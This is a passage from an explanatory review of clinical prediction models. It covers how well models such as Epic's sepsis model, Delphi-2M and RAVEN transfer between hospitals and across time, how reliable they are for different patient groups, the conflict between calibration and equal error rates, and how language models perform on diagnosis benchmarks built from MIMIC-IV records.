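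Confusing units causes larger errors. American laboratories usually report creatinine, the waste product used to calculate eGFR, in milligrams per decilitre, and European ones in micromoles per litre. A result of 1.2 in the first unit is 106 in the second. Software that read 106 as milligrams per decilitre would put a patient with nearly normal kidneys in the highest band. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the average creatinine in a group of Dutch heart patients as 105.7 millimoles per litre, which is a thousand times too high, so the unit must be micromoles. The mistake is harmless in a table but would be harmful in a hospital's data feed.

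Reference ranges also differ between laboratories. A result of 45 for the liver enzyme ALT is high at a laboratory whose upper limit is 40 and normal at one whose limit is 55. A model that receives "high" or "normal" instead of the number would get different inputs for the same result.

Value bands raise a similar problem. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) calculated ten bands for each measurement from intensive-care records in Boston, then used the same bands at two health systems in Chicago. For some measurements, the Chicago results were spread across the bands quite differently than the Boston results. Calculating new bands at each hospital would correct for an analyser that reads 5% high. But a moderately raised result in a hospital with very sick patients would then get the same token as a barely raised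 result in a hospital with healthier patients.

Before a model can run on another hospital's records, someone has to match the two hospitals' codes. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) applied RAVEN, an event model from New York, to records from Stanford. They could use only 25% of the rows because Stanford coded many items differently and RAVEN's vocabulary had no tokens for others, such as vital signs.

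Hospitals order tests differently even when they use the same codes. An order for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is a warning sign at a hospital that measures it only when doctors suspect sepsis, but means almost nothing at one that tests every emergency patient for it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model for adults in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's data into a score, and every hospital used the same weights.

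In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or data source that was not used to build it. The team tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

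External validations of this version of the sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a later study by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), suggests several reasons for the poor performance. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. Another is that its developers had tested it against labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

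Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis as the label. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, with the old version running in the background on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

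The table shows the new version's results when each health system's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

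The scores run from 0 to 100, and a hospital can't rely on another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer cases. The AUC was highest where visits were shortest, probably because short visits include many people with minor problems, whom any model can easily rank below a patient with sepsis. So the higher AUC at MetroHealth doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at distinguishing between seriously ill patients.

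The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against using the scores of such patients. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model detected about 42% of all cases there. False alarms remain common. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Depending on the health system, only one in 24 to one in 69 scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began.

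Epic changed the algorithm, the label and the training site at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much local training helped. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Generative models in new places

Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on the records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80 without retraining or adjusting it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the UK Biobank test described earlier, which used the same one-year gap. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

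The loss is small given how much was missing. The Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or body mass, and the team had to convert pre-1995 diagnoses from an older edition of the code book. But Delphi-2M uses no blood tests, so problems with analysers, units or reference ranges could not affect it. Denmark is also a fairly easy test for a British model, since both countries are wealthy and have public health systems.

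The predicted probabilities can also be inaccurate even when AUC falls only slightly. As described earlier, Delphi-2M predicts much higher rates of some diseases for people with any hospital record. The Danish diagnoses came from a hospital register, so the model would have treated nearly everyone with a recorded diagnosis as a hospital patient. This could raise the predicted rates for most of the population while hardly changing how people rank by risk.

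The test of RAVEN was harder. Gao and colleagues trained it on the records of about 1.3 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Unlike Curiosity, it predicts all the events of a patient's next visit in one step. They used it to predict which Stanford patients would receive each of six new diagnoses within a year of leaving hospital. They compared RAVEN, which received no labelled examples, with four models trained on Stanford patients.

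When trained on at most 128 labelled examples of patients with the disease and 128 without, all four local models did worse than RAVEN on lupus and high blood pressure. When trained on all the available examples, the best local model did better than RAVEN on every diagnosis. The table gives the AUCs for four of the diagnoses.

| New diagnosis | Best version of RAVEN | Best local model, all examples |
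|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

These figures slightly overstate RAVEN's performance. Gao and colleagues tested three versions, which differed in how much weight training gave to diagnoses already in the patient's record, and the table shows the best result for each disease. A hospital would have to choose one version in advance. For coeliac disease, the version the team used for its main results in New York scored only 0.572. The estimates are also imprecise, because only 20 patients in the test developed lupus and only 21 developed coeliac disease.

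In another way, the comparison is unfair to RAVEN, because the local models could use the three-quarters of the data that RAVEN could not. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing inputs rather than differences between patients in New York and California, and the study can't separate the two. But a hospital that installs a model from elsewhere would face both problems, so the combined loss is what matters for that decision.

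### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model's average performance across a whole hospital can hide a group of patients for whom it works badly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose dividing an outside hospital's patients into those who resemble the patients in the training data and those who don't, and measuring performance in each group.

They do this with an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original data from them as closely as it can. They train it only on patients from the hospitals where the prediction model was developed. It reconstructs data from unusual kinds of patient less accurately, so the reconstruction error indicates how unfamiliar a patient is. They set the cut-off so that 90% of the development patients counted as familiar. They can share the autoencoder with other hospitals without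 sharing any patient records.

The team tested the method on 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. A logistic regression predicted who would die within 30 days. The researchers trained it on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every hospital.

They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a death and 0 for survival. A lower score is better. The overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. If 80% of patients were familiar and scored 0.020, and the other 20% scored 0.074, the hospital's overall score would be 0.031. Someone who saw only the overall score could not tell that the second group's was much worse.

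The score was markedly worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. At three, a substantial share of patients were unfamiliar, and the researchers recommend adapting the model before using it there. At the other two, few patients were unfamiliar, so the hospitals could use the model unchanged and withhold predictions for anyone the autoencoder flagged.

The Brier score exaggerates this contrast if unfamiliar patients are also sicker, which seems likely. If 2% of a group die and the model correctly gives everyone a 2% risk, the score is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.020. If 8% die and it correctly gives everyone 8%, the score is 0.074. The two groups in the example above could therefore have equally accurate probabilities. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also report that AUCs, which don't have this problem, differed between the groups.

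The method can also help to explain why a model does worse at an outside hospital. The team gave extra weight to outside patients who resembled the development data, to see whether the model would then do as well as it had where it was developed. At three hospitals, weighting removed most or all of the gap, so differences between the patients probably explained it. At hospital 5, much of the gap remained. The death rate there was 2.7%, or 2.8% after weighting, compared with 3.4% at the other four. The researchers suggest that similar patients may have had a different risk of dying there. But the hospital had only about 45 deaths among its 1,672 patients, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points after weighting could easily be chance.

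An event model may not need a separate autoencoder, because it already assigns a probability to every token in a patient's record. The average training penalty described earlier is high for records unlike those in training. Burkhart and colleagues calculated it for 5,000 hospital stays from each of their three health systems, and for each system's records, that system's own model had the lowest penalty. A hospital could use the penalty to flag individual patients. Both unusual illness and unusual paperwork would raise it, so the flag would need testing before anyone relied on it.

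### A later year

A model can also become out of date in the hospital where it was built. Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (*DT-Transformer*, 2026) trained a model with Delphi-2M's design on 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of 11 hospitals. On patients left out of training, its median AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.871. When the team gave it records up to the end of 2022 and tested it on new diagnoses in 2024, the median fell to 0.713.

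Most of that fall probably comes from predicting further ahead. The next diagnosis was typically only 42 days away, whereas the 2024 diagnoses came one to two years after the last record. On the patients left out of training, the median AUC was above 0.75 for predictions up to a year ahead and above 0.70 at three years, so 0.713 is close to what the longer interval alone would produce. The result suggests that the model became only slightly outdated in two years. It gives no evidence about other hospitals, because the test used the same hospital group and mostly the same patients. Surprisingly, the model predicted deaths in 2024 less well than age and sex alone did, with an AUC of 0.693 compared with 0.716.

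ReClaim, the model trained on insurance claims, did less well on data from after its training period, as reported earlier.

New treatments can change what a blood result means. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, usually lower eGFR by a few points in the first weeks but then slow kidney disease for years. If the 63-year-old woman started one, her eGFR might fall from 63 to 59. A model trained on records from before these drugs were common would probably then predict a higher risk of kidney failure for her, even though the drug lowers that risk.

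The formulas laboratories use can also change. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and many American ones adopted a new equation after 2021. For a woman of 63 with a creatinine of 1.03 milligrams per decilitre, the old equation gives 58 without its adjustment for Black patients, and the new equation, which has no such adjustment, gives 61. The change of equation alone would move her above 60, the cut-off for moderate kidney disease. In a model's input data, this would look like an improvement in her kidney function, and fewer patients would receive the diagnosis the model was trained to predict.

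Diagnosis codes have also changed. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in October 2015. The new edition has several times as many codes, so one old code often corresponds to several new ones, and developers who train a model on records from both editions have to decide how to match them.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. A generative model also has a fixed vocabulary. Delphi-2M's covers chapters I to XVII of ICD-10, but the code for Covid-19 is in chapter XXII, so the model can neither predict the disease nor use it as an input, although it can learn from the diagnoses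 that follow. Adding a new disease would require a new token and retraining.

These changes can happen at any time, so the results of a successful external validation eventually go out of date. Hospitals therefore need to keep comparing a model's predictions with outcomes after they start using it.

### Does training on large collections make a model easier to move?

Supporters of event models argue that learning to predict every kind of event, rather than one outcome, should teach a model general patterns of illness that hold in any hospital. The most direct evidence comes from Burkhart and colleagues, who used 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. They first trained event models to predict the next token, a stage known as pretraining. They then used each model's internal summary of a patient's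 first 24 hours to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or a dangerously high potassium. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Model | Trained at the same health system | Trained at another |
|---|---|---|
| Event model | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| Decision trees | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 |

The event model lost 0.025 and the decision trees about 0.08, but pretraining may not explain all of this two-thirds reduction, because the comparison was probably unequal. The event model's summary is a list of numbers, so the team had to fit a logistic regression to turn it into a prediction. They appear to have fitted this regression on patients from the health system where they tested the model, while the decision trees had no such local step. If so, the event model's 0.785 reflects its performance after adaptation with local outcomes, not its performance when installed unchanged.

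Even on that reading, the result is useful, because an imported event model with a simple local adjustment scored within 0.01 of decision trees trained entirely on local patients. The team also cites earlier work in which a model from Stanford quickly matched the best local performance in Boston and Toronto after some further training on local records.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's results. Experts had already converted all three sets of records to a common format, which removed most of the coding problems that left RAVEN with a quarter of its data. All the patients were in intensive care, where staff measure much the same things in any hospital. The study also did not simulate patients' futures, so it doesn't show how well a model's trajectories would transfer.

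Training a single event model on data from all three hospital systems also helped only slightly, raising the average AUC from 0.810 to 0.816. This matters for Curiosity, which learned from a much larger pool of data and which Epic plans to offer to the hospitals that contributed to it. Each hospital supplied only a small part of the training data, so the model's predictions could easily reflect average practice rather than local habits.

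Burkhart and colleagues found that shared models were most useful where local data were scarce, and that locally trained models became competitive after about 3,000 patients. A small hospital therefore has the most to gain from a model built elsewhere, but it also has the fewest outcomes to check the model against.

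## Are the predictions equally reliable for all groups of patients?

The predictions are probably not equally reliable for all groups, although few researchers have checked thoroughly. Those who compare groups often find differences. For example, one model that predicts death in intensive care was less accurate at ranking patients by risk among those aged 80 and over than among younger adults. A model can be less reliable for a group because the training data include few of its members, because doctors record their illnesses less completely, or because the same test result means something different for them. Incomplete recording is the hardest of these causes to detect, because the records used to test the model have the same gaps.

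### Who is in the training data

UK Biobank, which supplied Delphi-2M's training data, recruited about 500,000 volunteers aged 37 to 73 between 2006 and 2010. On average they are healthier, richer and better educated than the British population, and a larger share of them are white. A model trained on their data may underestimate disease among people who didn't volunteer.

Participants also had to be alive to join, which distorts the records from earlier in their lives. Suppose 1,000 people develop a cancer at 50 and 900 of them die before 60. A study that recruits people at 60 can include only the other 100. Its records would show about a tenth of the true rate of that cancer at 50, and everyone who had it would appear to have survived at least ten years.

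Shmatko and colleagues compared the yearly death rates that Delphi-2M predicts with UK Biobank's records and with national figures. Many deaths that appear in the national figures are missing from UK Biobank, and the model's estimates reflect this gap. It therefore probably underestimates the risk of death for an ordinary person in their forties or fifties, even though its AUC for death is 0.97. The team says the same bias affects its estimates for diseases that often kill, such as cancer.

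*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* evaluates TransformEHR, a generative model of health records, on patients of whom 92% were men. Its AUC was 0.616 for men and 0.556 for women. A conventional model did worse for both, at 0.566 for men and 0.494 for women, so for women it was no better than chance. Adding information about patients' social circumstances raised the conventional model's AUC slightly more for women than for men.

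Collecting more data doesn't always correct differences in reliability between groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, then added another 1,000 from the same hospital or a different one. At hospital 458, adding data from any hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients of other ethnicities. At hospital 420, accuracy improved overall and for white patients but sometimes fell significantly for everyone else, even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Adding data from hospitals with more patients from a particular group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group.

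Some of these losses could be chance. Each test used 400 patients, so a group that made up a tenth of them had only 40, and one changed prediction would move its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The training sets were also much smaller than Curiosity's. But the study shows that overall accuracy can improve while accuracy for a smaller group falls. Tan and colleagues got the best results for individual groups by combining extra data with recalibration.

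### Whose illness gets recorded

The best-known example of a biased label comes from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. Obermeyer and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of how much care each patient needed. Its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients, but Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm understated their needs.

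A model could predict exactly that one patient will cost $10,000 next year and that another, equally ill, will cost $7,000 because she finds it harder to get appointments. If the programme accepted everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it would still turn away the second patient, who already receives less care. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that an audit that compared the algorithm's predictions only with costs could not have found this problem.

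Diagnosis codes can cause the same error. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show rates of 8% and 5%. A model that predicts these rates will look perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it will direct screening away from the group in which doctors miss more cases. Obermeyer's team could detect the error by comparing costs with recorded illness, but to find undiagnosed cases, researchers would have to examine a random sample of patients, as described earlier.

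Modenesi and colleagues also re-examined the algorithm using a public synthetic version of the original data, and treated its score as a prediction of chronic illness. They found no detectable error overall, but when they grouped the records by the characteristics that best predict illness, they found that the score underestimated illness in the sickest third and overestimated it in the rest.

Black patients were over-represented in that third, which accounts for part of the racial difference. Correcting the score for all very sick patients would remove only that part, because the average error differed between Black and white patients even within that third. These results apply to real patients only to the extent that the synthetic data resemble them.

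### Whose normal results differ

Creatinine comes from muscle, and men on average have more muscle than women. With the current equation, the same creatinine level gives an eGFR of 61 for a 63-year-old woman and 82 for a man of the same age. Her result is close to the cut-off for moderate kidney disease, while his is unremarkable.

An event model that receives creatinine as a value band gets the same tokens for both patients. It can learn the difference if it also receives their sex. Curiosity normally receives the patient's sex, except when the record is too long to fit in its context window. It would then have to infer sex from indirect evidence, such as a visit to a gynaecologist.

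Adjusting for race is more contentious. The older eGFR equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which would have raised the same woman's eGFR from 58 to 67 if the laboratory had recorded her as Black. A Black woman with failing kidneys could therefore have waited longer for a diagnosis. *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing medical AI, cites a review that found at least thirteen widely used algorithms, including eGFR, whose race adjustments had harmed patients. A model trained on diagnoses from those years could reproduce the delay in its predictions even if developers removed race from its inputs.

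Sometimes the measurement is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and dark skin can make the reading too high. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite a 2020 study that compared these readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. Among patients with a reading of at least 92%, Black patients were three times as likely as white patients to have a true level below 88%.

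### What tests by group have found

Delphi-2M's inputs do not include ethnicity or any measure of local deprivation. It still predicts lower disease rates for white people and higher rates for people from deprived areas, presumably because these groups differ from others in past diagnoses, weight and smoking. UK Biobank's records show the same pattern. These differences in predictions are not errors if the true rates differ by the same amount.

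Shmatko and colleagues also tested whether the model ranks people equally well in five ethnic groups and at different levels of deprivation. They published a list of diseases for which its AUC may differ between groups. A disease's absence from that list is only weak evidence that the model performs equally well across groups. The team left out age and sex brackets with fewer than six cases, which removes many rare diseases in small ethnic groups. It also used a strict correction for the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a group's AUC would have to be about four standard errors from the average for the disease to be listed, so if the standard error were 0.03, a difference of 0.10 would go unreported.

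Waxler and colleagues did not test Curiosity's accuracy or calibration in any subgroup, but say future work should. A later study, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, tested Curiosity on 3,000 adults sent home from emergency departments after coming in with abdominal pain. Its predicted probabilities of what would happen next had a median error of 1.3 percentage points, but the abstract gives no results by age, sex or ethnicity. About 123 of the patients (4.1%) returned within 30 days and were admitted, too few to compare most groups.

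*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that uses data from the first six hours in intensive care to predict death within 30 days. When the researchers tested its calibration by group, its average prediction was off by 2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients, and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction for 1,826 patients whose ethnicity was "other" or unknown. They recommend recalibrating the model for both groups before anyone uses it.

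That model's AUC was 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.853 for those aged 80 or over. Most patients over 80 in intensive care are seriously ill, so their risks may be more alike and harder to rank. The lower AUC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's probabilities were less accurate for older patients.

### How many patients a test needs

If a test finds no difference between groups, there may be none, but the test may also have included too few patients. Roy and colleagues built an audit procedure called KAISEN and tried it on synthetic patients, so that they knew which differences were real. They give a formula for the smallest difference in sensitivity that an audit can reliably detect:

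smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of patients with the disease in the smaller group, and p is the share of them the model flags, which the researchers set at 30%. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Solving for n gives the number of cases needed in each group.

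| Difference in sensitivity | Cases needed in each group | Patients in each group at 2% prevalence | Patients in each group at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 82 | 4,100 | 410 |
| 10 percentage points | 330 | 16,500 | 1,650 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,320 | 66,000 | 6,600 |

In each of Curiosity's tests on new diseases, fewer than 75 patients developed the disease. Even with 75 cases, if 12% were in Black patients, there would be only nine. An audit could then reliably detect a gap in the share of cases caught only if it was about 60 percentage points or more. If a model caught 70% of cases in white patients and 30% in Black patients, the audit would probably miss the difference.

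One of KAISEN's own tests had a similar result. Sensitivity or false-alarm rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The test could reliably detect only differences of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues therefore want audits to report, with every result, the smallest difference they could reliably detect.

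An audit can also miss bias if it checks the wrong features. KAISEN includes a check on whether a model relies on proxies, which are features that indirectly reveal a patient's group. The check classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when the researchers gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases of bias and gave no warning.

Most hospitals don't have 66,000 patients from each minority group, but Cosmos, Epic's pool of records, covers about 300 million patients. Epic could therefore test Curiosity for fairly small differences between groups in how reliably it predicts common diseases. This would mainly require computing power, because simulating 60 trajectories for each of 66,000 patients means running about four million trajectories per group.

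### Changing only the description of the patient

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's background. They have reason to expect bias because language models learn partly from text written by clinicians who treat groups differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

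Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 24 configurations. Each patient was one of four races and either a man or a woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and gender, while others only hinted at them through a name. They compared every answer with the answer for a white man with the same condition.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. All average differences in estimated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's background. For the same white male patients, the share of answers that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Differences in prompt format and in the software that ran the models may explain some of that range.

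This is good evidence against a large racial bias in how these models rate pain, but weaker evidence against one in their opioid decisions. In an earlier experiment with four of the models, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in these decisions. The models also gave structured answers to written cases, and the results might differ in a conversation with a real patient.

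Answers changed more often in other experiments. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how five language models judged the urgency of emergency cases. Swapping the patient's gender and first name changed 9.9% to 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When researchers reran unchanged prompts on six models, between 2.5% and 23.7% of the decisions changed. If answers change in 12% of cases after a gender swap and in 9% without one, gender probably explains only a small part of the 12%.

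*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tries to reduce this noise by making each model choose its most probable token at every step. That helps, but Young and Matthews cite tests in which accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs of models set up to give the same answer every time.

Other details about a patient may matter more than race and sex. One audit of emergency triage compared the models' decisions with what later happened to the patients. Mentioning a psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

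The correct interpretation of a blood test result can differ between groups of patients. A haemoglobin of 12.3 grams per decilitre is within the usual range for a woman but low for a man, so a model that gave both the same advice would be wrong about one of them. A fair test would need doctors to decide in advance which answers should differ between groups.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

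Even with perfect data, a model usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. One definition requires the model to be well calibrated in each group, so that among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the disease, whichever group they belong to. Another requires equal error rates, so that the model misses the same share of cases in each group and wrongly flags the same share of patients without the disease. If the disease is more common in one group than another, a model can meet both definitions only if it makes no mistakes.

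Prevalence often differs between groups. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56% of emergency patients aged 65 or over were admitted to hospital, compared with 31% of younger patients. The next table uses similar rates for a hypothetical model that is perfectly calibrated in both groups and gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%. The hospital flags everyone with a risk of 80%.

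| Per 1,000 patients | 65 or over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 560 | 320 |
| Given an 80% risk | 600 (480 admitted) | 200 (160 admitted) |
| Given a 20% risk | 400 (80 admitted) | 800 (160 admitted) |
| Share of admissions flagged | 86% | 50% |
| Share of other patients wrongly flagged | 27% | 6% |

The model misses half of the younger patients who need admission but only 14% of the older ones. To catch 86% of the patients who need admission in both groups, the hospital would have to flag another 571 younger patients whose risk is only 20%. It would then wrongly flag 73% of the younger patients who don't need admission, compared with 27% of the older ones. It would also flag younger patients while ignoring older patients with the same risk.

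The conflict follows from how the measures are defined:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV]

If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups, but the outcome is more common in one of them, its false-positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom it flags) must differ between the groups. The only exception is when the model produces no false positives in either group.

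Roy and colleagues found a similar conflict in their synthetic data. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced the difference in error rates in all 48 of their tests. Recalibrating each group separately made the probabilities more accurate, but reduced the difference in error rates in only 19.

Hospitals therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters most for each use. Roy and colleagues would prioritize equal rates of missed cases for sepsis alerts, because a delay can kill, and for readmission predictions, because flagged patients get extra help. They would prioritize calibration for predictions of death in hospital, because doctors and families use the predicted probability when they discuss how far to continue treatment. Calibration would also matter most for the 63-year-old woman's predicted risk of kidney disease if she and her doctor were using it to decide on a drug.

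Neither kind of equality corrects for missed diagnoses, because hospitals measure both against recorded outcomes.

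## How well do language models interpret test results?

Language models now name the right diagnosis in most written cases, including many drawn from real hospital records. On one set of patients with abdominal pain, three open models scored between 59% and 68% in 2024, and several of their successors reached nearly 90% in 2026. Language models are less reliable when they must decide which evidence to gather, and probably also when they must infer a diagnosis that isn't stated in the notes. Most evaluations score only the final answer, so they show little about how often a model misread a result along the way.

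### The abdominal pain test of 2024

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the records of 2,400 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston collection described earlier. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Each model was first given only the history of the current illness. It then had to request an examination, blood tests or scans, which the software supplied from the record, and could give a diagnosis at any point.

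The best of the three models, Open Assistant, was right in 54.9% of cases, or 67.8% when it received all the useful information at the start. Four hospital doctors who diagnosed 80 of the patients from the same full information outscored the models by 16 to 25 percentage points. The models also ordered too few tests. For patients with pancreatitis, Open Assistant requested pancreatic enzymes, the blood test that usually confirms or rules out the disease, only 56.5% of the time.

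The models often failed at a task that needs no medical knowledge. The team gave each model a test result with the laboratory's reference range and asked whether the result was below, within or above it. For a potassium of 3.1 with a range of 3.5 to 5.0, the answer is "below". Llama 2 Chat recognised 50.1% of the high results but only 26.5% of the low ones, which is worse than random guessing among the three options. Open Assistant did best, recognising 77.2% of the high results and 70.2% of the low ones.

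The diagnoses also depended on things that shouldn't matter. Presenting the examination, blood tests and scans in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered another model's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. More information often reduced accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher with the history and blood tests alone than with the full record. The best order and selection of information differed between diseases, so a doctor would have needed to suspect the right disease before knowing how to present the case.

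Hager's team did not test the best models of the time because the rules for using the records kept them from sending the data to commercial systems such as GPT-4. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released shortly before Hager's paper appeared, diagnosed the same four diseases with about 95% accuracy. But the prompt listed the four diseases, so random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

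### Newer models on the same patients

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, repeated the version of the test that supplies all the information (*MIMIC-Note-Extract*, 2026). They also built a larger test in which the model has to request the information. It has 10,000 cases of 19 diseases, including heart attack, pneumonia and meningitis. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

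| Model | Original abdominal cases, all information supplied | 10,000 new cases, model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (2024 test) | 67.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The larger models are now about level with the doctors in the 2024 study, who scored roughly 88% to 93% on their 80 patients. Even Qwen3.5 2B, with 2 billion parameters, beat Open Assistant, which had 70 billion. But Qwen3.5 2B was far less accurate when it had to collect the evidence itself, and it often repeated requests it had already made.

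The second column probably overstates every model's performance. The prompt listed the 19 possible diagnoses, and a doctor in an emergency department has no such list. The software could also supply only tests that the patient had actually had, and otherwise replied that the test was unavailable. If a model requested a heart scan and none was available, that reply was a clue that the doctors probably didn't suspect the heart. The same leak of information from doctors' decisions helps event models predict diagnosis codes.

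A model can also reach the right diagnosis without the evidence a doctor would want. For pancreatitis, Schwethelm and colleagues checked whether each model had obtained at least one result on inflammation, one on pancreatic enzymes and one on severity, which doctors use to decide how urgently to treat the disease. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 94.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 78.7% of cases at its minimal reasoning setting but in 47.1% at its high setting, although its overall accuracy across the 19 diseases rose from 81.9% to 84.2%.

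*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) describes MIRA, a system that orders tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions in a simulated hospital record. On more than 500 MIMIC-IV cases, it performed at or above the level of two groups of physicians. A chat program played each patient and answered only from the history in the clinical notes, so a doctor had already done much of the work of deciding which complaints mattered.

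### The right diagnosis after an incomplete assessment

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Another language model plays the patient, and each case has a hidden list of questions and actions that the clinicians considered necessary. The model being tested has 32 turns to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis.

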